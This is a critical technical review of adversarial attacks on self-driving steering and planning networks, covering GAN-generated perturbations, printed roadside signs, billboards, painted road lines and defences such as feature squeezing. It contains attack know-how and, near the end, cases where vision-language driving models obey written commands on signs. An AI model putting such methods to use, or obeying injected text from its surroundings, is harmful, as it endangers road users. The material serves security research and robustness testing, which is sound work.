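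By comparison, a shift of 0.3 is large. It is about three times the typical error of the networks that Deng and colleagues tested, and it exceeds the typical steering angle in their data, since a network that always drove straight ahead would have a root-mean-square error of only 0.21. Its size in degrees is less clear. Chernikova and colleagues report that the public Udacity recordings, which both studies used, store angles divided by 25. If Deng and colleagues kept that scale, 0.3 is 7.5 degrees. If the labels are steering-wheel angles, this would turn the front wheels by about half a degree, and the car would drift some 60 centimetres in one second at 20 metres per second. If they are front-wheel angles, the car would turn with a radius of about 20 metres.

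Deng and colleagues give two reasons for choosing 0.3 as the threshold. When they drew the resulting paths over a road image, the car clearly headed the wrong way at 0.3. They also found that the success rates of AdvGAN and the universal attack held steady below 0.3, while those of all five attacks began to fall from 0.3 upward. The second reason is weak if the aim is to measure danger, because it sets the threshold at about the level the attacks can reach.

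### The AdvGAN loss for steering

Deng and colleagues train the generator G to lower this loss:

loss = J(f(G(x)), f(x) + Δ) + α · L_GAN

G(x) is the altered image, and J measures the error between the network's output and a target, which is the original steering plus a shift Δ. If the network steers 0.05 on the original image and Δ is 0.3, the generator learns to produce an image on which the network steers 0.35. L_GAN is the usual GAN objective, and α, set to 1, weighs realism against steering error. This loss trains the generator to shift steering in the same direction for every image and penalizes overshooting the target, whereas the simple loss in the introduction rewarded any change in steering, in either direction and without limit.

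Xiao and colleagues' original loss had a third term, β · max(0, ‖r‖ − c), where r is the perturbation (the difference between the altered and original images). The term is zero until the perturbation's overall size exceeds a chosen bound c, and then it grows. Deng and colleagues omit this term and instead cap the change to each pixel value at 0.3 in either direction.

The discriminator seems to make the attack more successful as well as more realistic. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, attacks trained with the full loss fooled the classifier 98.3% of the time, compared with 91.1% when they removed the discriminator and kept the same limit on pixel changes.

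AdvGAN makes a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image. It is harder to find because the same pattern has to work on bends, straights and junctions, but it is easier to use because the attacker computes it once, before the drive, and doesn't need the current camera frame. Deng and colleagues built a universal version of AdvGAN, whose generator outputs one pattern for the whole data set.

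### Five attacks on three networks

The experiment used 33,805 Udacity frames for training and 5,614 for testing, all reduced to 128 by 128 pixels. The three networks were Epoch, from the Udacity competition; a version of DAVE-2; and VGG16, an image classifier whose last layer Deng and colleagues replaced to output a steering angle. These networks would have ranked sixth to eighth in the competition. Deng and colleagues left out the better entries, which take video sequences as input, because the attacks did not apply to them.

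Besides the two versions of AdvGAN, they tested three attacks that use no generator:

- The iterative gradient-sign attack (IT-FGSM) calculates in which direction each pixel should change to move the steering, shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in that direction, and repeats this five times.
- The optimised attack searches, for each image, for a small perturbation that moves the steering to f(x) + Δ, in up to 100 steps.
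- The universal optimised attack starts with a perturbation for one image, then goes through the data set and adjusts it a little for each further image.

The table gives the share of images on which each attack moved the steering by more than 0.3, with full access to the network.

| | Epoch | DAVE-2 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 33.6 million | 6.3 million | 68.2 million |
| Steering error without attack | 0.096 | 0.106 | 0.091 |
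| IT-FGSM | 59.2% | 31.8% | 16.2% |
| Optimised | 91.2% | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| Universal optimised | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| AdvGAN | 100% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| Universal AdvGAN | 99.8% | 96.4% | 96.3% |

When amplified, AdvGAN's perturbations resembled the yellow and white lane lines in the image. Deng and colleagues conclude that the generator had learned which features the networks use to steer, and they call AdvGAN the most dangerous of the five attacks for this reason. They also suggest that larger networks resist attack better. Only the IT-FGSM row gives this much support, and even there Epoch did worse than DAVE-2, a network about a fifth its size.

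### Did the attacks have equal budgets?

The attacks could change the image by different amounts, so ranking them means little. AdvGAN could change a pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 of the 255 brightness steps, which is enough to turn a mid-grey road surface light grey. IT-FGSM took five steps of up to 0.01 each, so it could change a pixel by at most 0.05. The optimised attack had no fixed limit, only a penalty on the size of the perturbation.

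Xiao and colleagues, in contrast, applied the same limit to every attack they compared. They used 0.3 for handwritten digits, which are nearly pure black and white and stay legible under heavy changes, but only 8/255, or about 0.03, for small colour photographs. Deng and colleagues' limit for road photographs matches the limit for digits and is nearly ten times the limit for photographs. The discriminator may have kept AdvGAN's actual changes well below that limit. But without measurements of the changes each attack made, the gap between AdvGAN's 98% and IT-FGSM's 16% on VGG16 cannot be attributed to the method.

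Other evidence suggests that the perturbation budget matters a lot. *Adversarial Driving* (Wu, Yunas and colleagues, 2021) compared perturbations of equal strength on a DAVE-2 network in the Udacity simulator. With a change of 1 to each pixel value, a one-step gradient-sign attack moved the steering by 0.478 on average. A universal perturbation moved it by 0.111, and random noise by 0.002. The gradient-sign method was the strongest here, although it was the weakest in Deng and colleagues' table. Its average effect also exceeded their threshold.

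The universal perturbation also stopped improving as Wu and colleagues raised its strength. It never moved the steering by more than 0.13 on average, while the gradient-sign attack reached 2.4, far outside the normal steering range. Their universal method stopped adjusting the perturbation as soon as the network steered to the intended side, so it did not aim for large deviations. Still, Deng and colleagues' universal attacks moved the steering by more than 0.3 on nearly every image, probably in part because their perturbation budget was larger. Deng and colleagues note that the universal optimised attack distorted images more than the others.

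The results support the more modest finding that all three networks fail on almost every frame when an attacker with access to their weights is allowed to alter the pixels this much. The success rates do not show whether the networks would also fail under changes too small to see.

### Transfer between driving networks

Deng and colleagues then tested the images altered to attack one network on the other two. They left out IT-FGSM and the optimised attack, which need the target network's gradients for every new image.

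| Made against | Tested on | Universal optimised | AdvGAN | Universal AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | DAVE-2 | 5.4% | 0.1% | 3.7% |
| Epoch | VGG16 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| DAVE-2 | Epoch | 9.8% | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| DAVE-2 | VGG16 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 8.4% |
| VGG16 | Epoch | 3.9% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| VGG16 | DAVE-2 | 30.0% | 0.1% | 1.7% |

The average over all 18 cases is about 4%. This surprised Deng and colleagues, because adversarial examples often transfer between classifiers. They suggest, but did not test, that classifiers for the same task learn similar boundaries between classes, while steering networks may fit the same data with quite different functions. The threshold also excludes partial transfer, since an image that shifts the second network's steering by 0.25 counts as a failed attack. They report no result for random noise of the same size, so it is unclear whether AdvGAN's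 0.1% is better than chance.

Low transfer is an obstacle for an attacker without the weights, and Deng and colleagues advise companies to keep their networks secret. But their attacker trains a substitute network without querying the target. Xiao and colleagues trained a substitute to copy the target classifier's outputs and attacked the copy. On colour photographs, this fooled the target in 10% to 13% of cases. When they kept retraining the copy on the target's outputs for the generator's latest images, the rate rose to between 79% and 82%. Deng and colleagues did not try this on steering networks, so their 4% is a poor guide to what an attacker who repeatedly queries the target could do.

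A manufacturer testing its own network has the weights, so the white-box results apply and it can find failures despite low transfer. But suppose it saves 5,000 AdvGAN images as a regression test, retrains the network, and finds that the network now steers correctly on nearly all of them. This may only mean that the images were specific to the old weights. To learn whether the network has become more robust, the company has to train a new generator against it. Low transfer also makes it doubtful that these failures reveal something difficult about the road itself, such as a faded lane line, which would probably cause errors in several networks.

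### Four defences

Adversarial training adds altered images to the training data, paired with the correct steering. Deng and colleagues retrained each network five times, once with the images from each attack. AdvGAN's success rate stayed between 98.3% and 100% in all 15 cases, even when the added images came from AdvGAN itself. The largest drop for any generator-based attack was on DAVE-2, where training on universal AdvGAN images lowered that attack's success rate from 96.4% to 89.5%. IT-FGSM's success rate fell much more, from 16.2% to as little as 3.1% on VGG16.

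These results partly answer an objection to the original AdvGAN paper. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) pointed out that the defended classifiers in that paper had trained only on gradient-sign examples, so AdvGAN's success against them might not carry over to other defences. Deng and colleagues did train on AdvGAN's own images, but they added only a fixed batch. Their result shows that this form of adversarial training fails, but it takes less computation than a stronger form that computes new examples against the current weights throughout training. In *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues designed adversarial training for networks with internal perception, prediction and planning stages, which they describe as the first work of its kind.

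Defensive distillation trains a second network to reproduce the outputs and some internal values of the first, which makes the second network respond more smoothly to small changes in its input. On Epoch, it cut IT-FGSM's success rate from about 60% to near 10%. It also weakened the optimised attack but did little against the other three attacks.

Another defence monitors computing load for signs of an attack. IT-FGSM and the optimised attack calculate gradients for every frame, which delayed each prediction by 0.04 to 0.24 seconds and raised GPU use by 17 to 36%. A trained AdvGAN generator added about 0.005 seconds, and the universal perturbations added almost nothing, so a monitor would probably miss them.

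Feature squeezing was the only defence that worked to some extent against all five attacks. It reduces the number of colours in each image and smooths neighbouring pixels, then compares the network's steering before and after squeezing. A large difference suggests an attack, because squeezing usually disrupts fine-tuned perturbations. With an alarm threshold of 0.01, it caught nearly every attacked image but flagged 40% of normal ones. At 0.05, which Deng and colleagues consider the best setting, it detected 78% of attacks with 5% false alarms.

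At 20 frames per second, a 5% false alarm rate still means one false alarm per second on average. A car could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, which would help if false alarms are scattered. But neighbouring frames look alike and may well trigger false alarms together. The tests also assumed an attacker who ignores the defence. Deng and colleagues mention a method that gets around feature squeezing but dismiss it as too slow for a moving car, since it needs 20 to 30 seconds per image. That argument does not apply to AdvGAN or universal perturbations, because the attacker does the slow computation beforehand and could include the squeezing step in the generator's training.

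### The attacker inside the car

These attacks all alter the camera images rather than the physical road. Deng and colleagues assume that malicious software installed in the car, for example through an over-the-air update, alters the images before they reach the steering network. Chernikova and colleagues similarly assume that the attacker has taken over one of the car's control units and sends forged camera images over an internal network that does not check who sent a message.

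An intruder with that much control might not need adversarial examples, and could perhaps forge the steering command instead. Deng and colleagues argue that crude fake images would be noticed on the car's display while small perturbations would not, but a forged steering command would not show there either. The intruder may also be able to copy the network's weights, in which case low transfer offers no protection. These attacks are therefore more convincing as a test of a network's sensitivity than as a forecast of how criminals would crash a car. Printed roadside signs, as in PhysGAN, need no access to the car's software.

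The tests were also open-loop, so they cannot show whether a car would recover from a shift of 0.3. Wu and colleagues tested their attacks while the car was driving. Their gradient-sign attack pushed it off the road within seconds, and the universal perturbation mainly made sharp corners hard to take. Attacks that search for painted road lines in a simulator also score the car's actual path.

### UniAda: steering and speed together

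All the networks above only steer. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) attacks networks that also control acceleration. The same group had already published the method in 2024 in *IEEE Transactions on Reliability*. UniAda is a white-box attack that uses gradients directly, without a GAN, and computes one perturbation for a whole driving clip.

UniAda has one loss for steering and one for speed. Each falls as the network's output moves further in the chosen direction, such as steering right or speeding up. UniAda adds the two losses with adjustable weights, because fixed weights can let one control dominate. In one clip with fixed weights, the speed error grew quickly while the steering error stayed small. UniAda compares how fast the two losses are falling and shifts weight to the slower one. On one network, this raised the average steering error to 29.2 degrees, from 22.2 with equal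 weights.

The tests covered 14 clips, seven from the CARLA simulator and seven from real roads. CILR and CILRS are conditional imitation networks, which copy human or expert driving and also take a route instruction, such as "turn left". MotionTransformer takes the camera image and optical flow as input.

| Network | Clips | Pixel limit (of 255) | Average steering error | Average speed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
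| CILRS | Simulated | 2 | 29.2° | 22.3 km/h |
| CILR | Simulated | 2 | 25.6° | 19.6 km/h |
| MotionTransformer | Real | 5 | 3.5° | 11.0 km/h |

These pixel limits are far below AdvGAN's 77, and every attack in the comparison had the same limit. The errors on CILR and CILRS are therefore better evidence that the networks are sensitive to changes people would hardly notice. Some clips also show why speed errors matter. In one clip, when the car should have stopped for a pedestrian, the perturbation raised CILRS's speed output by 22.9 km/h and changed its steering by 39.9 degrees.

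The experiment does not isolate the effect of optical flow, so it does not establish that flow protects a network. Zhang, Keung and colleagues altered only the camera image and left the flow input clean, but in a car that computes flow from its camera, altered frames would affect both. They also tested MotionTransformer on different clips, from real roads, so its lower errors could have several causes.

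UniAda's perturbation is "universal" only across the frames of a clip, which number 15 to 66, and it is scored on the same frames it was fitted to. The results give no evidence that it would work on a different street. It also transferred poorly between networks, even from CILRS to CILR, which share most of their design and their training data. Deng and colleagues also found weak transfer, but between networks that were far less alike.

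### Attacks on newer planners

Recent attacks on larger driving systems have moved away from GANs. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses flow matching, a generative method that learns to move random noise towards realistic images, here in a single step. The attack converts a camera image into the noise that would have produced it, slightly changes both the noise and its movement towards an image, and generates the image again. It repeats this 50 times, each time pushing the driving network's internal features further from their original values. Features for the lower part of the image, where the road is, count three times as much as the rest.

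They attacked TransFuser, the camera-and-LiDAR agent, and SimLingo, which builds on a vision-language model. An attack counted as successful if the car collided, left the road or strayed far from its lane. The flow-matching attack succeeded 88% of the time against TransFuser in ordinary traffic and 87% of the time against SimLingo in daylight. An attack that shifts colours did better on TransFuser, at 97%, but damaged the images severely. Its images scored about 0.2 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.88 for flow matching.

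Zeng and colleagues call this a grey-box attack because it doesn't use the part of the system that plans the path. It does use gradients from the Transformer that processes the network's image features, so the attacker needs the Transformer's weights or a close substitute. They report that the altered images transfer well between systems, unlike those of Deng and colleagues. Each image takes about 6.7 seconds to alter, over a thousand times as long as a trained AdvGAN generator added per frame. This is fast enough for tests on recordings but too slow to alter frames as the car drives.

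An attacker may not need gradients or transfer. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) simulated three kinds of camera interference in CARLA: blur from sound waves that shake the image stabiliser, coloured strips from electromagnetic signals, and faint ghost objects added to the image. It tuned none of these to the driving agents. With blur on every frame, TransFuser's driving score fell from 100 to 0.13, and InterFuser's from 74 to 1.5, although the LiDAR data remained intact.

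These tests were closed-loop, but they used a single route of 1,130 metres, and the results are erratic. InterFuser scored 100 under several settings of the electromagnetic attack, which is higher than its score with no attack. The collapse under constant blur is too large to be due to chance, but the smaller differences between settings could easily be. Sahu and colleagues also trained a detector that compares images from the three cameras with each other and with the previous frame. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, but it had been trained on the same three attacks, and the attackers did not know about it.

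## PhysGAN: printed roadside signs that alter steering

An attacker who uses AdvGAN has to alter the camera images inside the car. In *PhysGAN*, Kong, Guo and colleagues (2019) trained a GAN to design an advertisement that someone could print and put up beside the road. They wanted one printed sign to mislead the steering network in every frame as the car approached, even as the sign's size and angle in the image changed, and to look like the advertisement it replaced. The attacker could not change anything else in view, such as the road or the sky. They presented the work at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2020.

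### Training one sign on a whole approach

PhysGAN has four parts: an encoder, a generator, a discriminator and the network under test. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The encoder turns a video clip of 20 frames into a list of numbers. It consists of the tested network's own convolutional layers, which extract features from images.
2. The generator turns these numbers, in place of the usual random ones, into a picture of a sign.
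3. The discriminator compares the generated sign with the original advertisement. It receives only the signs, without the road around them.
4. A program pastes the generated sign into all 20 frames, and the tested network computes its steering for the original and the altered clip.

Kong and colleagues used motion-tracking software to locate the sign's four corners in every frame. To paste the sign, the program stretches the rectangular picture to fit the four-sided shape those corners form.

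Training adjusts the generator to lower this loss:

L = L_GAN + λ · β · exp(−d/β)

L_GAN is the usual GAN objective, applied to the signs, and λ is again a weight. The number d measures how much the steering for the altered clip differs from that for the original, for example as a mean squared error. If the sign doesn't change the steering, d is zero and the exponential part equals β. If β is 100, for instance, the exponential part drops to 37 when d reaches 100 and to 14 when d reaches 200. Each further increase in d therefore lowers the loss by less, which limits how far the steering term can outweigh realism.

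Because d covers the whole clip, a sign that works at only one distance does little to improve the generator's loss. But the sign doesn't have to cause an error in every frame. A few large errors can produce the same mean squared error as many moderate ones, and large errors are easiest to cause in the last frames, where the sign is largest.

Kong and colleagues say that the sign's pixel values should stay close to the original's, but the loss has no term for pixel difference, so the likeness depends on the discriminator. They call the results visually indistinguishable from the originals and show pictures of them, but report neither pixel distances nor human viewers' judgements.

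For this white-box attack, Kong and colleagues modified the tested networks to take 20-frame clips instead of single images, then retrained them. The results below are for these modified versions.

### Results on recorded scenes

The digital tests used seven clips of straight and curved roads from three public driving video datasets. The original roadside signs were too blurred to judge how closely the generated signs resembled them, so Kong and colleagues replaced them with advertisements for McDonald's and the Apple Watch. The sign filled less than 1% of the first frame in each clip and, at its largest, between 0.8% and 8% of the frame, depending on the clip.

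The PhysGAN paper tested DAVE-2 and two Udacity networks, Epoch (called Cg23 in the paper) and Rambo. The table gives the mean squared steering error, in squared degrees, averaged over the seven clips.

| Change to the picture | DAVE-2 | Epoch | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sign | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Random noise on the sign | 2.9 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Gradient-sign attack on the sign only | 10.7 | 40.7 | 15.8 |
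| PhysGAN sign | 103.4 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| Gradient-sign attack on the whole picture | 160.8 | 145.5 | 163.6 |

The squared error of 103.4 on DAVE-2 corresponds to a typical error of about 10 degrees. PhysGAN changed only the roadside sign and caused between half and two thirds of the squared error that the gradient-sign attack caused by changing every pixel. A version of that attack limited to the roadside sign did much worse, but it was a weak baseline because it computed its changes from the middle frame alone.

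### Printed signs on a campus road

For the physical test, Kong and colleagues filmed drives towards an advertising board on a straight campus road and trained DAVE-2 on the recordings. They trained PhysGAN against this network, printed the resulting signs and pasted them on the board. Then they filmed new approaches at 20 mph, starting 70 feet (21 metres) away, and ran the network on the new footage.

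On DAVE-2, the mean squared steering error was 73.94 with the PhysGAN sign, 23.48 with the RP2 sign and 2.12 with the original sign, or typical errors of about 8.6, 4.8 and 1.5 degrees. RP2 is an earlier method, originally used to make classifiers misread traffic signs, that Kong and colleagues adapted to steering. It computes its pattern for a single scene, which put it at a disadvantage over a car's whole approach to the sign. PhysGAN also produced larger mean squared errors than RP2 on Epoch (99.23 against 25.15) and Rambo (87.56 against 32.54).

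Kong and colleagues list the error in each of the 20 frames from one drive past each DAVE-2 sign. The table gives the average size of these errors, in degrees, for each group of five frames.

| Frames | Apple, original | Apple, PhysGAN | McDonald's, original | McDonald's, PhysGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 6–10 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 11–15 | 0.6 | 9.9 | 0.7 | 4.6 |
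| 16–20 | 0.5 | 12.6 | 0.7 | 12.0 |

The error grows as the sign fills more of the view. The altered McDonald's sign had little more effect than the original over the first half of the approach, and its error first exceeded 10 degrees in frame 15. The two signs pushed the steering in opposite directions, which is possible because the loss rewards any difference.

The mean squared error in the Apple drive is exactly 73.94, the headline figure for DAVE-2, so that figure comes from one drive past one sign. The same calculation for the McDonald's drive gives 50.1. In their introduction, Kong and colleagues write that PhysGAN misled the "average" steering angle by up to 21.85 degrees in digital tests and 19.17 degrees in physical ones, but both figures are the largest error in any single frame. The first comes from Rambo on a curved road. The second comes from the final frame of the McDonald's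 drive, whose average error was 4.8 degrees.

Some baseline figures are also wrong. With random noise on the printed sign, DAVE-2 has a reported mean squared error of 2.48 and a largest error of 1.02 degrees, but a mean squared error cannot exceed the square of the largest error. In the digital tests, DAVE-2 and Epoch have identical results for the original sign in five of the seven clips, which suggests a copying mistake. All these numbers are small, so correcting them would probably not change the comparison with PhysGAN.

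The danger of these errors again depends on whether the angles measure the turn of the front wheels or of the steering wheel. With the Apple sign, the error averaged 11 degrees over the last ten of the 20 frames, which cover about 1.2 seconds if the frames are evenly spaced. In that time, an 11-degree turn of the front wheels would move the car nearly 4 metres sideways, while the same turn of the steering wheel would move it about 27 centimetres. Kong and colleagues describe the labels in the Udacity data as steering-wheel angles but don't specify the unit for their own recordings.

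### A driver who followed the network's errors

Those tests were all open-loop. Kong and colleagues also had a person steer a car at 5 mph, because results from a simulator might not carry over to the road. For each frame, they calculated the network's steering error, and the driver steered by roughly that amount for one second before the next frame. With the PhysGAN sign, the car reached the kerb in 10 seconds, after about 22 metres. It had strayed 1.5 metres from its path, compared with 1.09 metres for RP2, 0.47 for the original sign and 0.29 for random noise.

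Here the camera moved with the car, so earlier steering errors changed where later frames were taken from. The sign evidently still worked from at least some of those positions, which could not be tested with the recorded drives.

The drive is much weaker evidence about how a car would behave with the network in control. Each error lasted a full second, whereas a steering network normally processes many images in that time and can correct itself. The driver followed the angles only approximately, and Kong and colleagues do not report repeated drives, so the 41-centimetre difference between PhysGAN and RP2 could be due to chance. Turning the front wheels by about one degree is enough to cause a drift of 1.5 metres over 22 metres, and a small correction would undo it. Kong and colleagues do not mention training their campus network on off-centre views, from which the original DAVE-2 learned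 to make such corrections.

### DeepBillboard, with and without a network in control

*DeepBillboard* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) had already misled steering networks with a roadside billboard, without using a GAN. Its algorithm starts with a board of one colour and goes through recorded frames of a drive towards it. For each frame, it uses the gradient to find the board's most influential pixels and proposes changes to them, which it generally accepts if they raise the total error over all frames. Changing only a few pixels per frame reduces conflicts between frames, and a separate term favours printable colours. The finished board is visibly patterned and does not imitate an advertisement.

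Zhou and colleagues drove past printed boards in sunshine, under cloud and at dusk. The average steering errors ranged from 4.86 to 26.44 degrees, about a third to three quarters of what the algorithm had predicted from the training videos. Kong and colleagues give no such comparison, so it is unclear how much of PhysGAN's effect was lost in printing.

In 268 of 900 frames, the error exceeded 19.8 degrees. Zhou and colleagues chose this threshold because they calculated that an error of that size would take a car one metre off its path in a third of a second at 20 mph. But they calculated this as if the car were already moving at that angle to its path. Turning the front wheels by 19.8 degrees would shift the car by only about half a metre in that time.

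A DAVE-2 variant trained on images cropped to the road surface was the hardest network to mislead, though its average error still reached 25 degrees in one scene. It may have learned to ignore the roadside, but its layers also differed from those of the original DAVE-2. Training the same network with and without cropping would show whether cropping helps.

*PhysGAN* does not compare its signs with DeepBillboard's, even though Cong Liu worked on both papers and both used the same seven road scenes. Its results suggest that training on a car's whole approach to a sign works better than training on a single frame, but they don't show that a GAN causes larger errors than direct optimisation. The GAN's clearer benefit is that it makes the sign less conspicuous.

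von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum (2023), in *DeepManeuver*, rebuilt DeepBillboard's method and tested it in the BeamNG simulator, with a DAVE-2 network steering the car. On a straight road, billboards designed to push the car left made it crash in only 3 of 1,500 runs. Billboards designed to push it right succeeded in about 99%. von Stein and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's training data, which contained more right turns than left.

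The DeepManeuver paper explains that an attack built from recordings can weaken once the car leaves its original path, because the camera then views the billboard from positions that the recordings did not include. Its method therefore moves the simulated car one step at a time and updates the billboard after each step, while trying to preserve the billboard's effect on earlier steps. This raised the success rate for left turns on the straight road to between 21% and 30%, depending on the billboard's resolution. A PhysGAN sign might need similar training to work reliably on a moving car, but the hand-steered test is too small to show whether it would.

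### Attacks on current systems

Few tests of printed objects have used current end-to-end systems. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025), Li, Liu and colleagues tested physical attacks only on object detectors, in simulation, and left advanced end-to-end systems to future work. Results for detectors may not predict how a car will drive. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a study in which attacks that made a detector fail more than 70% of the time could still leave the complete driving system unaffected.

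In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four planners that use left, front and right cameras. Each planner scores a fixed set of possible paths and picks the best, so an attack only has to make a dangerous path score higher than the safe one. The researchers trained one patch per planner, a patterned rectangle that does not have to resemble anything, and pasted it onto vehicles in recorded images without printing it. The table shows the percentage of scenes in which the chosen path led to a collision that was the car's fault.

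| Planner | No patch | Random patch | Trained patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3 | 2.2 | 13.6 |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3 | 9.2 | 10.7 |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.9 |

The patch was a serious problem for DiffusionDrive and GTRS-Aug but made little difference to GTRS-DP. Changing the whole front-camera image by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps was far more effective, producing collision rates of 26% to 51%. The two unaltered side-camera views did not protect the planners in that test. It is still unknown whether extra cameras help against patches, because Bouzidi and colleagues did not vary the number of cameras in the patch test. Their "attack success rate" is less informative than the collision rate, because random patches scored between 42% and 55% on it while barely affecting collisions.

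*Beyond Crash* (2026) reports a physical test in which the network did steer the vehicle. The vehicle was supposed to drive straight while a phone screen showed it a sequence of patches. In one environment, a patch for turning right shifted the steering by 10.0 degrees on average, and a patch for driving straight brought it back to 0.2 degrees. The vehicle followed the whole sequence in both environments. An attacker with a screen can therefore change the attack as the car moves, which a printed sign does not allow.

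Other studies attack driving systems built on vision-language models, which take in images and produce text. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) put patches on a bus shelter and a motorway billboard in CARLA and tested three such systems with one front camera. Their black-box attack needed about 6,000 queries per patch, comparing each answer with a dangerous target sentence, such as advice to turn right into a concrete barrier. The systems recommended the dangerous action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without an attack, though these are not crash rates. The errors lasted for 6.2 to 7.8 frames in a row, or three to four seconds, so averaging over a few frames would not remove them.

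*Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes tests on small robot cars, with patches on a real stop sign and on another vehicle. In one example, a robot drove past the stop sign. Even without an attack, the robots completed only 72% of their drives, so some failures under attack would have happened anyway.

Systems that can read may also act on ordinary writing. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a model received six camera views and an instruction to drive ahead, but turned right because a billboard read "TURN RIGHT". The test used edited street photographs. The model did not follow every sign, and drove on past one that read "Road Closed". In *CHAI* (2025), a sign with a written command changed a model's decision from braking to turning left, although pedestrians were crossing there and the model listed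 them in its reasoning. Signs in Spanish and Chinese also worked, which could make the attack harder for English-speaking passers-by to recognise.

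## Painted road lines found by search in a driving simulator

In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) painted black lines on roads in the CARLA simulator, let a network drive over them, and recorded whether the car left its lane. Unlike PhysGAN, their method used neither recordings of earlier drives nor the gradients of the network it attacked. It tried the possible patterns one by one. An extended study, *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, Garimella and colleagues, 2019), used Bayesian optimisation, a search method for time-consuming trials, to choose each new pattern from the results of the earlier ones.

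A program drew the lines on a canvas of 200 by 200 pixels, as wide as the road, and laid the canvas over the road surface. A single line had two parameters, its position and its rotation. Two parallel lines had a third parameter, the gap between them, and two independent lines had four parameters in total. Length, width and colour stayed the same. Boloor and colleagues chose black lines because they resemble skid marks and traces of roadworks, which would confuse few human drivers.

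The two networks tested came with CARLA, and both turn the image from one front camera into steering, throttle and brake commands. The imitation network learned from human driving in the simulator and also receives the car's speed and a route command such as "turn left". The other network learned by trial and error from rewards. Some patterns caused failures in both networks, but the trial-and-error network failed more often. It also drove worse on unfamiliar roads with no painted lines, so most experiments used the imitation network.

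### How Bayesian optimisation chooses the next drive

Each simulated drive took 20 to 40 seconds. Covering the four parameters of two independent lines on a grid with 20-pixel steps would take 12,960 drives, or three to six days for one stretch of road. (Boloor and colleagues give 45 days, which does not fit their other figures.) Bayesian optimisation saves drives by building a statistical model that predicts how well an untested pattern would work. It proceeds as follows:

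1. Run some drives with random patterns and give each a score, such as how far the car strayed. Boloor and colleagues ran 400.
2. Fit the model to these scores. For any untested pattern, it gives a predicted score μ and an uncertainty σ.
3. Use μ and σ to calculate which untested pattern is most worth trying. This takes no simulated driving.
4. Run that one drive, add its score to the data, update the model and return to step 3. Boloor and colleagues did this 600 times.

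The model is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar patterns get similar scores. Here, the correlation between two scores is 0.52 for patterns a distance ℓ apart and 0.14 for patterns 2ℓ apart, where ℓ is a scale fitted to the data. Before any drives, the model predicts zero everywhere. After a single drive that scored 8, it would predict 4.2 for a pattern ℓ away and 1.1 for one 2ℓ away. Its uncertainty is lowest near patterns that the simulator has already run.

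The rule in step 3 is called expected improvement. It calculates by how much a new drive would beat the best score so far, y, on average, counting a worse score as zero:

expected improvement = (μ − y) · Φ(z) + σ · φ(z), with z = (μ − y)/σ

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best score so far is 10. For a pattern close to the best one, the model predicts 10.5 with an uncertainty of 0.2, which gives an expected improvement of 0.50. For a pattern in a barely explored region, it predicts 6 with an uncertainty of 5, which gives 0.60. The search tries the second pattern because its small chance of a large gain is worth more on average than the first pattern's nearly certain small gain.

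According to Frazier's *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018), the method suits problems in which each trial takes minutes or hours, only a few hundred trials are possible, no gradients are available, and there are at most about 20 parameters. Simulated drives fit this description fairly well. A genetic algorithm doesn't need gradients either, but it generates new tests from only the best few, whereas the Gaussian process in Bayesian optimization is fitted to the results of every drive, including those in which the car stayed in its lane.

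Over 1,000 drives, Bayesian optimisation found more successful patterns than random search or grid search on straight roads, left bends and right bends. During the first 400 drives, it did about as well as random search because those drives were random. The count may include many near-copies of one pattern, so it doesn't show that the search found more kinds of failure.

The method is still in use. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) applies a Gaussian process to driving scenarios, with time-to-collision as one possible score. It draws one plausible function from the model at random and tests the scenario where that function is highest, instead of using expected improvement.

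### Choosing what to maximise

A crash either happens or doesn't, so a score based on crashes alone gives the search no sign that a pattern came close. Boloor and colleagues compared three graded scores. Each covers the frames in which the painted lines are in view, and the last two compare the drive with one on the unpainted road:

- The steering sum adds up the steering angles. The search maximises it to send the car right and minimises it to send the car left.
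- The steering difference adds up the absolute differences between the steering angles with and without the lines.
- The path deviation measures the distance between the car's positions with and without the lines.

The table gives the percentage of the 600 guided drives in which the imitation network's car entered the opposite lane, left the road or hit something. A drive can count in more than one column.

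| Road | Score | Opposite lane | Off the road | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Steering sum | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight | Path deviation | 76.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Straight | Steering difference | 77.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| Left bend | Steering sum | 81.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Left bend | Path deviation | 35.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Left bend | Steering difference | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
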